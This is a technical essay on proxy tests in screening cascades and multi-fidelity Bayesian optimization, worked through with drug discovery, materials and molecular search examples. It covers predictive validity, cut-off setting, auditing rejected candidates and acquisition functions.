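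Greater accuracy is better than ten times as much testing only in the last row, where good candidates are rare and the screen is already highly selective. Scannell and Bosley limit their conclusions to cases where at most a tenth of candidates are good and at most a tenth pass. Those limits cover laboratory screening but not clinical trials, where a quarter of the candidates may succeed.

The model also assumes a normal distribution. Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions, but not always. The model is most likely to fail at the very top of the ranking. Suppose one compound in 1,000 interferes with the test and scores 5 standard deviations above average, whatever its medical value. These false signals would lower a ρ of 0.50 only to 0.49. But a company that selected the top 0.1 percent would pick almost only these compounds, and the average true value of its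 selection would fall from 1.7 standard deviations to about zero. Testing more compounds would only produce more false signals. *From ranking to decision* (2026) similarly argues that a computer screen should be judged by whether it reliably puts the best candidates at the top, and not mainly by its overall correlation.

### Did worse screens make drugs more expensive?

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even as research tools improved. This trend is known as Eroom's Law, after Moore's Law of ever-cheaper computing, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over part of the same period, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

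Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that when a laboratory model of a disease predicts human benefit well, it soon leads to good drugs, and companies then have little reason to keep working on that disease. Models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to safe and effective ulcer drugs. Research moves on to diseases with poor models, and those models stay in use because they never lead to a cure. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies were too keen on fast tests of isolated molecules, which are easy to count and manage but predict human benefit less well.

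Scannell and colleagues' most striking example is antibiotics. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested perhaps a few hundred dyes in infected mice and found the first sulfa drug. Around 2000, GSK ran 67 automated screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against single bacterial proteins, and none led to a broad-spectrum candidate worth testing in people. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds on a test with a ρ of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million on a test with a ρ of 0.2. In the selection model, the first is about 2.2 standard deviations better than average and the second only 1.1.

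Nobody measured either correlation, however, and other explanations are possible. GSK wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, and its compound collection may have been poorly suited to antibiotics. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk had even less chemistry to choose from, and that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s with methods like his. The wider historical argument also lacks measurements. The model shows that a small fall in predictive validity could cancel huge gains in speed, but there is no record of whether predictive validity fell over time.

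Stroke research gives clearer evidence of a poor proxy. By 2007, researchers had found some benefit in animals for at least 883 candidate drugs and had tested 97 of them in people. Only two clearly worked. Tirilazad was one of the failures. The typical animal received it 10 minutes after the stroke, while the typical patient in the failed trials received it after 5 hours. Larger animal studies with the same timing would have measured the effect of early treatment more precisely, without showing whether the drug worked hours later.

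Companies often overlook such problems because they judge a project by its chance of passing each stage. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, point out that two trials can have the same pass rate even if one is far more informative. Their model distinguishes between the result a study observes, the result it would give without sampling noise, and the drug's real worth. A larger study reduces the sampling noise, but only a better kind of test brings the noise-free result closer to the drug's real worth.

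In their example, 39 percent of candidates pass the test regardless of its predictive validity. Raising the validity from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a relative increase of 18 percent in the chance that a passing drug will be profitable, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a relative increase of only 1.5 percent. The second gain is small partly because the test is lenient. Only about 2.3 percent of all candidates are profitable, so if 39 percent pass, even a perfect test can't raise a passing drug's chance above 6 percent.

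Scannell and colleagues estimate that research up to Phase I costs about $100 million for each drug that reaches it, including the cost of failures. In their financial model, raising the combined predictive validity of that research from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per drug. This value depends on their assumptions about profits and on the normal model, but the estimate suggests that companies should be willing to pay a lot to find out which of their tests work.

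### Setting the cut-offs

A company with several tests has to decide how many candidates to pass at each stage. If the early cut-offs are too strict, it loses good candidates, and if they are too lenient, it spends most of its budget on bad ones.

Woo, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, developed a method for cascades of computer models:

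1. Run every model on a sample of candidates and estimate how the scores vary together.
2. For any set of cut-offs, use this estimate to predict how many candidates will reach each stage and how many will pass the last one.
3. Choose the cut-offs that find the most candidates within the budget. If there is no fixed budget, choose those that minimise a weighted sum of the cost and the share of good candidates missed.

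They tested this on a simulated library of 100,000 molecules, of which 100 would pass the last stage. The four stages cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units per molecule. The table compares their cut-offs, chosen with equal weight on cost and missed candidates, with the common practice of passing a fixed percentage at every stage. Costs are relative to running the last stage on every molecule, and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring stages.

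| Rule | Found at ρ = 0.8 | Cost at ρ = 0.8 | Found at ρ = 0.5 | Cost at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised cut-offs | 99 | 14% | 96 | 50% |
| Pass the top 75% | 100 | 49% | 93 | 49% |
| Pass the top 50% | 98 | 16% | 69 | 16% |
| Pass the top 25% | 78 | 2.5% | 28 | 2.5% |

Passing a well-chosen fixed percentage of molecules at each stage does almost as well as using the optimised cut-offs. Passing half works well when ρ is 0.8 but loses nearly a third of the good molecules when ρ is 0.5. The method is mainly useful for working out in advance how strict to be.

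Strict cut-offs save money mainly by keeping molecules out of the last stage. Even when half the molecules pass each stage, so that only an eighth reach the last one, that stage accounts for 80 percent of the spending. Finding the last few good molecules is also disproportionately expensive. At a ρ of 0.8, the optimised cascade found 96 of the 100 good molecules for 11 percent of the full cost. The next three took another 3 percentage points, and the last one took almost 6. A company should therefore stop loosening its cut-offs when the next good molecule would cost more to find than it is worth.

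Woo and colleagues also tested the method on 104,733 real RNA sequences, looking for long non-coding RNAs, which cells do not use as instructions for making proteins. The last stage used the slowest program, which took 2.5 seconds per sequence. Across the cascades they tried, the computation per sequence found fell by 28 to 46 percent, compared with 76 to 87 percent in the simulation at a ρ of 0.8.

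Much of this difference comes from how common the targets were. The last program accepted 48 percent of the sequences, so even perfect earlier tests would have had to send it nearly half of them. The best cascade used 52 percent of the full computing time, close to that limit, and kept 96 percent of the sequences the last program would have accepted. Adding an early program can also reduce the savings. One program took 2.7 milliseconds and had a correlation of 0.93 with the last stage. Another took 83 milliseconds and correlated less well, and adding it to the best cascade reduced the savings from 46 to 44 percent.

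These savings are based on agreement with the last program, which is itself only a proxy. On its own, it classified about 84 percent of the sequences correctly. Running the fast program first raised accuracy to 86 percent, because the fast program rejected some sequences that the last program would have wrongly accepted.

High correlations do not guarantee large savings either. *Optimal high-throughput virtual screening pipeline for efficient selection of redox-active organic materials*, by Woo, Allam and colleagues, describes a cascade for finding battery materials with a high enough voltage. The proxy models had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the full calculation, but finding every suitable material still took 84 percent of the computation needed to run the full calculation on every candidate, and finding 80 percent of them took 59 percent. One reason is that the more accurate proxy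 models needed results from parts of the full calculation, so they still required considerable computation.

A cascade can save money without choosing better candidates than its best single test. *Beyond the Score* (2026) compared 20 ways of combining computer screens on five protein targets, with each method selecting the same number of compounds. When each selected 1 percent, a single machine-learning model found the most active compounds on average. Running the screens one after another did not improve on the best simple methods, whatever percentage was selected. The comparison did not hold computing time fixed, so a cascade could still be worthwhile if the best model is too slow to run on the whole library.

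Evaluators can also overfit when they choose a cascade. *Data driven selection of consensus docking pipelines for structure based hit identification* describes a system that tries 3,047,361 combinations of methods on compounds with known laboratory results and picks the best. With 50 such compounds, if every combination were useless and independent of the others, the best one would still show a correlation of about 0.6 with the laboratory results by chance. The combinations share many components, so the correlation from chance would be lower, but the chosen combination still needs testing on compounds that weren't used to select it.

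All these cascades use cut-offs and a test order set in advance, whereas an adaptive search uses earlier results to choose each measurement.

### Candidates that never get the definitive test

Woo and colleagues set their cut-offs for the RNA sequences by running all four programs on 4 percent of the data, including sequences that the early programs would have rejected. Drug companies can't do the same with human trials. Only candidates that pass the earlier screens are tested in humans, so a company finds out about the bad candidates it let through but not the good ones it rejected.

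Domagk's first promising dye protected mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. If he had used the cheaper dish test first and passed only the dyes that worked there, he would have rejected this one and seen no sign of a mistake. Similarly, the stroke researchers know that most of the 97 drugs they tried in people failed, but not how many of the other 786 would have worked.

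Testing only survivors also makes a good screen look poor. As the first section explained, correlation falls when the items cover a narrow range. If *v* is the fraction of the variance in screening scores that remains after selection, then

ρ² among survivors = *v*ρ² / (1 − ρ² + *v*ρ²)

For the top 1 percent of a normal distribution, *v* is about 0.097. A ρ of 0.5 in the full library becomes 0.18 among the compounds that pass the screen, and 0.6 becomes 0.23. To tell these two screens apart at two standard errors, a company would need about 2,900 definitive results for each, compared with about 390 for each if the compounds were drawn at random from the whole library.

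A statistician who knows *v* can reverse the formula and recover the original correlation. But this assumes that the same straight line holds below the cut-off, where there are no data. The correction also fails if the company let through some compounds with poor screening scores because they did exceptionally well in animals. These compounds may later succeed in people, which makes the screening score look less useful than it is.

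The direct remedy is to send a random sample of rejects on to the next stage. Each result then represents a known number of rejects, so the company can estimate how many good candidates it is missing.

The cost of auditing rejects depends on what the company wants to learn. Suppose a library of 100,000 compounds contains 100 good ones, and a screen with a ρ of 0.5 passes the top 1 percent. Under the normal model, about 23 of the 1,000 compounds that pass are good. The other 77 good compounds are among the 99,000 rejects, or about one in 1,300. Auditing 100 random rejects would add 10 percent to the cost of the next stage, and more than nine times out of ten it would find no good compounds. From that result, the company could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3,000 of the rejects are good.

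A small audit is much more informative if the next stage gives a score rather than just a pass or fail, because every compound then helps to estimate the correlation ρ, even if it is a bad drug. With 100 compounds drawn at random from the whole library, the standard error for a ρ of 0.5 is about 0.075, which is small enough to tell a useful screen from a nearly worthless one.

The company can also audit near misses more often than other rejects. In this example, about 45 of the 77 missed compounds are among the 9,000 just below the cut-off, a rate of one in 200. The company has to divide each result by the chance that it audited that compound to keep the estimate unbiased, as in the active policy for AI graders. It should still audit a few compounds with very low scores, because the normal model doesn't account for drugs like Domagk's, which the cheap test would have missed completely.

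Random audits become much harder at the later stages. A company can send a rejected compound for another laboratory test, but it can't ethically give people a drug that looked toxic in animals, and each trial would cost millions. (AI developers who run expensive tests only on models that exceed a cheap threshold have the same blind spot, although auditing a rejected model does not expose patients to a drug.)

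For these stages, Scannell and colleagues recommend testing the screen on drugs whose effects in people are already known and checking whether the scores match those effects. This costs far less than new trials, but it requires a disease for which many drugs have already reached patients. Most of those drugs also had to pass earlier screens, so the sample contains few of the compounds that a typical cascade rejects. Drugs discovered by accident are especially useful because a company can check whether its screen would have missed them. The major classes of antidepressants, for example, owe much to chance observations in patients.

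## How multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization chooses the next measurement

*Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization* (MFBO) is a search method that uses every result so far to decide which candidate to test next and whether to use the proxy or the definitive measurement. It fits one statistical model to the proxy and definitive results together. Peherstorfer and colleagues call this "fusion", as opposed to the "filtering" of a cascade.

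Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, use an example with 641 molecules. The target is each molecule's laboratory-measured solvation energy, the change in energy when it dissolves. The proxy is a computer simulation of the same quantity, which they estimate costs a tenth as much, so *w* is 0.1. They describe each molecule with ten numbers, from which one can calculate how similar two molecules are.

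Suppose a chemist wants the molecule with the highest measured value but has the budget to measure only a few dozen. The chemist can *compute* a molecule's value with a simulation or *measure* it in the laboratory.

### A prediction and an uncertainty for every molecule

A *Gaussian process* is a model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every molecule, including untested ones. It treats the unknown values of all the molecules as a single draw from a joint normal distribution, in which similar molecules have similar values. A function called the *kernel* sets the correlation between any two molecules. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, gives a common choice:

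*k* = exp(−distance²)

The distance between molecules depends on how much their descriptions differ, with more weight on the features that affect the property most. The chemist estimates those weights from the data.

In this example, the molecules' values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chemist has measured one molecule, A, and found a value of 1.0. For a molecule whose correlation with A is *k*, the predicted value is *k* × 1.0 and the remaining variance is 1 − *k*².

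| Molecule | Correlation with A | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, almost identical to A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| C, somewhat similar to A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| D, unlike any of the others | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With more measurements, the prediction becomes a weighted combination of all the results. For a given kernel, the remaining variance depends on which molecules the chemist has tested but not on the results, so the chemist can calculate before running a test how much uncertainty it would remove.

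### How a computed value changes the prediction of a measured one

MFBO puts the computed and measured values into the same Gaussian process. The *multi-task* form does this by multiplying two correlations, one between the molecules and one between the sources:

correlation between a computed value of one molecule and a measured value of another = ρ × *k*

If ρ is 0.9 and the computed value of D is 2.0, the prediction for D's measured value rises from 0 to 1.8, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.44. The prediction for an untested molecule whose correlation with D is 0.6 also rises, to 0.9 × 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.08. One computed value can thus change the predictions for many molecules that nobody has computed or measured.

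The *autoregressive* form instead uses the scale factor and varying correction from the first section:

measured value = *b* × computed value + discrepancy

The discrepancy has a Gaussian process of its own, so the model can learn that similar molecules have similar errors.

With two sources, the multi-task form is a special case of the autoregressive one, in which the discrepancy has the same kernel as the property. This restriction matters when the simulation's errors are similar across a whole family of molecules. Suppose A and C are in such a family, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95 even though their solvation energies have a correlation of only 0.6. If the chemist computes and measures A and finds a discrepancy of 0.4, an autoregressive model with the right kernels would predict a discrepancy of 0.38 for C, while a multi-task model would predict only 0.24.

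Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* that the autoregressive form usually needs a molecule's computed value to predict its measured value. Without one, the model has to predict the computed value first, which adds error. They also note that models that treat the source as one more input, such as the multi-task form, perform poorly when the link between sources is weak or varies greatly across candidates.

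### Uncertainty removed per unit of cost

An *acquisition function* scores each possible test, usually by dividing its expected benefit by its cost. The simplest measure of benefit is how much variance the test removes.

Consider D, whose measured value has a variance of 1. Measuring it without noise removes all of this variance at a cost of 1. Suppose the simulation has no noise either, so it always gives the same answer for the same molecule. The general formula in Takeno, Fukuoka and colleagues (2019), *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Max-value Entropy Search and its parallelization*, then gives a remaining variance of 1 − ρ² after computing D. So the computation removes ρ² of the variance at a cost of *w*, and it is better value than the measurement if

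ρ² > *w*

At a cost ratio of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.9, computing D removes 0.81/0.1, or 8.1 units of variance per unit of cost, compared with 1 for measuring it. If ρ is 0.3, computing D removes only 0.09/0.1, or 0.9, so measuring is slightly better. The break-even correlation is 0.32. This is lower than the 0.57 needed to estimate an average at the same cost ratio, because the calculation covers only the next test and leaves out the expensive measurements that have to follow.

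Computing D a second time adds nothing, since the simulation will give the same result, so the search has to move to another molecule or to the laboratory. With a ρ of 0.9, the remaining 0.19 of the variance comes from the discrepancy. The chemist can remove it by measuring D, or reduce it by learning about the simulation's errors on similar molecules. Measuring D would now remove only 0.19 per unit of cost, while computing another unfamiliar molecule would still remove 8.1. Even if the simulation had random noise, repeating it could not remove more than ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation for the noise-free average.

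The figure of 8.1 does not mean the chemist saves that much money. Computing D and then measuring it anyway costs 1.1 instead of 1. The computation pays for itself only if it lets the chemist skip some measurements or find better molecules to measure.

### Expected improvement

Removing variance is a poor goal on its own, because it gives equal credit for learning about hopeless molecules. The most widely used alternative is *expected improvement*. The improvement is the amount by which a new measured value exceeds the best one so far, or zero if it doesn't. Let Δ be the prediction minus the best measured value and σ the standard deviation of the prediction. The average improvement is then

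EI = Δ × Φ(Δ/σ) + σ × φ(Δ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of the given point.

For C, Δ is −0.4 and σ is 0.8, so EI is −0.4 × 0.309 + 0.8 × 0.352, or 0.158. The same calculation gives 0.070 for B and 0.083 for D. B has the highest prediction, but it is too similar to A to be much better. D could be excellent but probably isn't. C has the highest EI because its prediction is good and uncertain enough to allow a large improvement.

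This formula can't be applied directly to the simulation. Frazier explains that a cheap result never counts as a new best measured value, so its expected improvement is zero and the search would only ever use the expensive source. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues use a common fix:

score = EI × correlation between the computed and measured values / relative cost

The correlation is calculated for that molecule, given all the results so far. *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026) uses a similar formula to design materials.

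The fix is a rule of thumb that favours proxies more than the variance calculation does. It multiplies by ρ instead of ρ², so at a cost ratio of 0.1 it ranks computing D ahead of measuring it whenever ρ is above 0.1. At a ρ of 0.3, computing D scores three times as high as measuring it, even though computing it removes less variance for the same money.

The *knowledge gradient* avoids this problem because it measures the expected rise in the highest predicted value of any molecule, which a cheap test can cause. *Multi-Information Source Optimization* (Poloczek, Wang and Frazier, 2016) divides this expected rise by the cost of the test. At a ρ of 0.3, the computed value of D would have to be more than 3.3 standard deviations above average for D's prediction to exceed A's value of 1.0, so the computation is almost worthless by this criterion.

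### Max-value entropy search

Another approach chooses the test that gives the most information about the highest value in the collection. Wang and Jegelka (2017) showed in *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization* that this information is much easier to calculate than information about which molecule is best, because the highest value is a single number.

Their method draws many complete sets of plausible values from the Gaussian process and records the maximum of each set. For each sampled maximum *y*\*, it then calculates how much the uncertainty about a molecule would shrink if the chemist knew that its value could not exceed *y*\*. This may seem backwards, but the information that the maximum gives about a molecule equals the information that the molecule gives about the maximum. The score is the average over the sampled maxima of

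γφ(γ) / (2Φ(γ)) − ln Φ(γ)

where γ is (*y*\* − prediction)/σ. The unit of information is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

If a sampled maximum is 2.0, measuring C gives 0.120 nats of information and measuring D gives 0.078. Measuring B gives almost none. Its prediction is about five standard deviations below 2.0, so it is very unlikely to be the best molecule.

Takeno and colleagues extended the method to proxies. If D's measured value cannot exceed 2.0, high computed values become less likely, though the computed value can still exceed 2.0. They calculate the resulting reduction in uncertainty with a one-dimensional integral and divide it by the cost of the test. For D, computing gives 0.052 nats when ρ is 0.9 and 0.005 when ρ is 0.3. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (Maathuis, De Breuker and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approximation that reduces the value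 of a cheap test according to ρ² at each candidate.

The table compares the four criteria on D at a cost ratio of 0.1. Each number is the score for computing D divided by the score for measuring it, so a value above 1 favours the simulation.

| Benefit | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance removed | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected improvement × correlation | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge gradient | 7.3 | 0.004 |
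| Information about the highest value (sampled maximum of 2.0) | 6.6 | 0.7 |

The choice of criterion matters mainly when the proxy is poor. In that case, the rule based on expected improvement would keep running simulations when the other three would not.

### The loop, with one round worked out

A typical MFBO search has six steps:

1. Compute some molecules and measure a few, choosing ones that differ from each other.
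2. Fit the joint model to all the results, including the correlation between sources.
3. Score every combination of molecule and source by expected benefit divided by cost.
4. Run the test with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, unless the budget has run out.
6. Choose the molecule with the best measured value or the best prediction.

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues spend 10 percent of the budget on the first step, split equally between the two sources. If that 10 percent would cover four measurements, the chemist spends half of it on two measurements and the other half on 20 simulations. If a simulation never gets the highest score after that, the rest of the search uses only measurements, as in ordinary *single-fidelity Bayesian optimization* (SFBO).

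The following example uses correlation-weighted expected improvement, with a ρ of 0.9 and a multi-task model, to show how the search moves between sources. A is still the only molecule with a result.

| Molecule | Score for measuring | Score for computing |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.16 | 1.35 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Measuring A has already removed most of the uncertainty about B, so the remaining correlation between B's computed and measured values is only 0.38. The corresponding correlation for C is 0.86, and computing C gets the highest score.

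The chemist's next step depends on the computed value of C. If it is 2.2, C's predicted measured value rises to 1.95 and the score for measuring C rises from 0.16 to 0.95. This is higher than the 0.75 for computing D, so the chemist measures C. If the computed value is only 1.0, C's predicted measured value is 0.97 and the score for measuring it is 0.15, so the chemist computes D instead.

Some methods choose the candidate and the source separately. Lu and colleagues first choose the candidate, using a high but plausible estimate of its value, and then choose the source according to the remaining uncertainty. Other methods change the weight given to cost. *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) divides each score by the cost raised to an adjustable power. With a power of one half, a tenfold difference in cost changes the scores by a factor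 of only 3.2.

All these criteria account for only the next test. Frazier notes that planning several tests ahead is usually too hard to calculate, but that the loss from not doing so may be small. In one type of problem where researchers could calculate the best long-term plan, the knowledge gradient came within 2 percent of it. That problem involved deciding which candidates exceed a threshold, so the result may not apply to a search with two sources.

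### What paired results teach the model about bias

Each molecule the chemist both simulates and measures improves the correction for similar molecules, so the simulation becomes more useful for them.

The usual model can easily miss a constant offset because it assumes that the discrepancy is zero on average. Its correction therefore shrinks to zero for molecules unlike those with pairs. Suppose every computed value is 0.4 too low, including the one for D. After a single pair on A, the model would correct the value for C but not the one for D. Poloczek and colleagues assume a zero average by default, but suggest estimating a constant from the data when there is good reason to expect a bias in one direction.

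If the chemist updates the simulation software during the search, the old corrections may no longer apply. The chemist would then have to enter the new version as a separate source and collect new pairs for it.

### When the model assumes too close a link

Suppose the model uses a ρ of 0.9 when the true correlation is 0.3, and the simulation gives a molecule a value of −1. The model predicts a measured value of −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which puts the chance of beating A at less than one in 100,000. The correct prediction is −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.95, which puts the chance at about 9 percent. The search would drop this molecule, and the chemist would probably never learn of the mistake.

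The opposite mistake, setting ρ too high, is easier to notice. If a computed value of 2.0 leads to a prediction of 1.8 but such molecules average 0.6 when measured, the chemist pays for disappointing measurements that at least reveal the error. But estimating ρ requires both computed and measured values, and a search that overrates the simulation makes few measurements, so it can spend much of its budget before it corrects ρ. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, suspect that this is why an irrelevant proxy can make MFBO perform worse than a search without one.

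Some models cannot represent the true relationship between cheap and expensive values, however many pairs there are. Poloczek and colleagues model each cheap source as the target plus an independent discrepancy. This lets them combine several sources without ranking them by accuracy, but it means that the cheap values must vary at least as much as the expensive ones. No setting of this model can correctly describe a simulation that has the same spread as the measurements but is unrelated to them. One proxy that Mikkola and colleagues tested was the target with its sign reversed. The kernel in their main experiments cannot represent this negative correlation, although an autoregressive model could predict the target perfectly from the proxy by setting *b* to −1.

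With that kernel, the user must also choose a fidelity setting between 0 and 1 for the proxy. When the kernel's other parameters are *c* = 1 and δ = 0, a setting of 0.1 implies a correlation of 0.74 between the proxy and the definitive measurement, and a setting of 0.8 implies 0.98. Mikkola and colleagues tried settings from 0.1 to 0.8. With an irrelevant proxy, raising the setting made the standard methods fail. Even with an informative proxy, the search performed best at a setting of about 0.1 and worse at higher settings.

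## Where multi-fidelity optimization saved money and where it lost

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues compared MFBO with single-fidelity optimization (SFBO), which uses only definitive measurements. They used problems with known answers so they could see how much it would have cost each method to reach a good result.

### Savings on two test functions and three chemistry tasks

The researchers started with the Branin and Park functions, common tests for search methods that have two and four inputs, respectively. They made a proxy for each function by distorting it with a single parameter, so they could vary the proxy's quality and price separately. They then replayed searches on three existing datasets.

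| Property | Candidates | Definitive value | Proxy | *w* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to separate xenon from krypton | 608 porous materials | Detailed simulation (230 minutes) | Simpler simulation (15 minutes) | 0.065 | 0.98 |
| Solvation energy | 641 molecules | Laboratory measurement | Simulation | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Polarizability, or how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons | 1,134 molecules | Laboratory measurement | Quantum-chemical calculation | 0.167 | 0.99 |

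R² is roughly the share of the target's variance that the proxy accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match.

To compare the searches, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated a *discount*:

discount = (cost of SFBO − cost of MFBO) / cost of SFBO

Each cost is what that search spends to reach a target of 90 percent of the improvement that SFBO achieves over its whole run. A discount of 0.6 means MFBO reached the target at 40 percent of SFBO's cost. If MFBO never reaches the target, the discount is −1. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different starting data.

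| Setting | *w* | R² | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test functions, good proxy | 0.1 | Above 0.9 | Up to 0.53 and 0.33 |
| Test functions, poor proxy | 0.5 | Below 0.75 | At best −0.07 and −0.11 |
| Three chemistry tasks | 0.065 to 0.167 | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.68, 0.59 and 0.56 |
| Polarizability with a spoiled proxy | 0.5 | 0.49 | −1 for one method |

(The paper's text gives −0.07 and −0.11 as the best results for the poor proxies, while a caption gives them as the worst.)

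With a good proxy, multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization (MFBO) saved more than half the cost on every chemistry task. Most of the money still went to definitive measurements, even though most of the tests were cheap. In the 2024 version of the study, 60 to 80 percent of the tests on the chemistry tasks used the proxy. If a proxy test costs a tenth as much as a definitive measurement, those tests account for only 13 to 29 percent of the spending.

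The researchers made the polarizability proxy less accurate and more expensive. If we take 0.49 as the squared correlation, the variance calculation in the previous section still makes the proxy almost as good value as a measurement, since it removes 0.49/0.5, or 0.98, units of variance per unit of cost. But that calculation covers only the next test, and here two simulations cost as much as one measurement.

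Sabanza-Gil and colleagues also mapped the discount for the two functions across many combinations of proxy cost and quality. It generally rose as the proxy became cheaper and more accurate, and on the Park function it turned negative when R² was close to zero. *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (2024) treats the choice of acquisition function as an open problem, alongside the proxy's cost and correlation. However, both types of acquisition function saved the most in the same region of the maps.

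### The saving depends on when the search stops

MFBO often improves quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose SFBO's best molecule is 10 units short of the true best at the start and 1 unit short at the end. The target is then a shortfall of 1.9. If SFBO reaches it after spending 20 and MFBO after spending 8, the discount is 0.6. But if MFBO then gets stuck at a shortfall of 1.5, it never matches SFBO's final result, and using that result as the target would give a discount of −1 for the same two runs.

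The measured discount depends heavily on the choice of target. In the 2024 version of the study, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues set the target at twice MFBO's final shortfall and gave MFBO a discount of 1 if SFBO never reached it. When MFBO found the best molecule, its shortfall was zero, so SFBO had to find that molecule too. The chemistry discounts were 1, 1 and 0.67, and the spoiled polarizability task gave 0 and 0.03. The 2025 version set the target by SFBO's progress instead. The chemistry discounts were then 0.68, 0.59 and 0.56. On the spoiled task, where the 2024 discounts had suggested little harm, one method's discount fell to −1.

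The newer measure also has a flaw. Under its formula, a search that reaches the target at three times SFBO's cost scores −2, which is worse than the −1 for a search that never reaches it. An average near −1 could therefore result from several outcomes.

### A rule of thumb, and what R² does to it

From these results, the researchers suggest using MFBO when *w* is below about 0.1 and R² is above about 0.8. They present these limits as guidance, not a guarantee of savings. In the 2024 version, the limits were 0.2 and 0.75.

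The evidence for the exact numbers is limited. They come from two mathematical functions, and the researchers chose the three chemistry tasks because each already had a cheap, accurate proxy. The polarizability proxy, at a *w* of 0.167, costs more than the newer rule allows, yet it saved at least 56 percent. In the degraded version of that task, the proxy was both more expensive and less accurate, so we can't tell which change made the results worse.

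A chemist also has to know R² before the search. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated it from 100 random points with both values, but the budget for each chemistry search equaled the cost of only 30 definitive measurements. With a *w* of 0.1, ten pairs would cost as much as 11 definitive measurements. If those pairs showed a correlation of 0.90, the 95 percent interval for R² would run from about 0.39 to 0.95. The rule is therefore easiest to apply when earlier projects have produced paired measurements.

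There is also a question about what R² means here. The paper describes it as the result of fitting a straight line between the proxy and the target. With an ordinary fit, R² is the squared correlation, ρ², which can't be negative. Yet the paper reports some values at or below zero. Its formula for the Park function also implies a ρ² above 0.9 however much the parameter distorts the proxy, although the unfavourable setting has an R² below 0.75. The researchers therefore probably scored the proxy at face value, without first correcting its offset or slope:

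R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between proxy and target) / (variance of target)

Let *d* be the proxy's average error and *s* its standard deviation, both measured in standard deviations of the target. The formula then becomes

R² = 2ρ*s* − *s*² − *d*²

| Proxy | ρ² | R² at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average and spread, with a correlation of 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Perfect except that every value is half a standard deviation too high | 1.00 | 0.75 |
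| Perfect except that its values vary half as much around the correct average | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Perfect except that every value is 1.5 standard deviations too high | 1.00 | −1.25 |

The imaginary AI benchmark in the first section, which ranked five models perfectly but scored each one 20 points too high, would have an R² of −2.65.

Face-value R² can never exceed ρ², so any proxy that passes the limit of 0.8 has a correlation of at least 0.89 with the target. But the limit also rejects proxies that a simple correction would make excellent. A chemist whose proxy fails should calculate ρ² from the same pairs and, if it is much higher than R², fit an offset and slope before giving up on the proxy.

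Bias may still have caused losses in these experiments, because the model couldn't fully correct it. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues used a kernel that treats the proxy as the target plus an independent discrepancy, so it assumes the proxy has a slope of 1 against the target. On the Park function, the savings shrank as the distortion grew, even though the correlation stayed high. A model that estimated the slope might have preserved more of the savings.

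Proxies well below the limit can also help with prediction. In an appendix, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues predicted chemical reaction yields using two proxies with R² values of 0.43 and 0.60, assumed to cost 0.01 and 0.1 times as much as a real yield. They compared a model trained only on real yields with one trained on a mix, with 60 percent of the budget spent on real yields and the rest on the proxies. A budget equal to ten real yields covered 6 real yields, 30 results from the better proxy and 100 from the worse one for the mixed model. That model had lower errors at every budget they tried, but they tested the predictions on only ten reactions and did not run a search.

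### A drug search with three kinds of test

In *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025) used MFBO to direct a partly automated chemistry laboratory. They were looking for molecules that block histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. They excluded a chemical group found in most existing drugs of this type because it makes the drugs hard to deliver and to dose safely.

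The search could use any of three tests. Docking predicts by computer how a molecule binds to the enzyme. A single-dose test measures how much of the enzyme's activity the molecule blocks at one concentration. The definitive test was a dose-response curve, which gives the IC50, the concentration that blocks half the activity. The team set the tests' relative costs at 0.01, 0.2 and 1, respectively, based mainly on how long each takes.

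The researchers first generated about 5,000 molecules that the laboratory could plausibly make, and gave the model existing data on known inhibitors. The search then ran for two rounds, each with a budget of 100 units.

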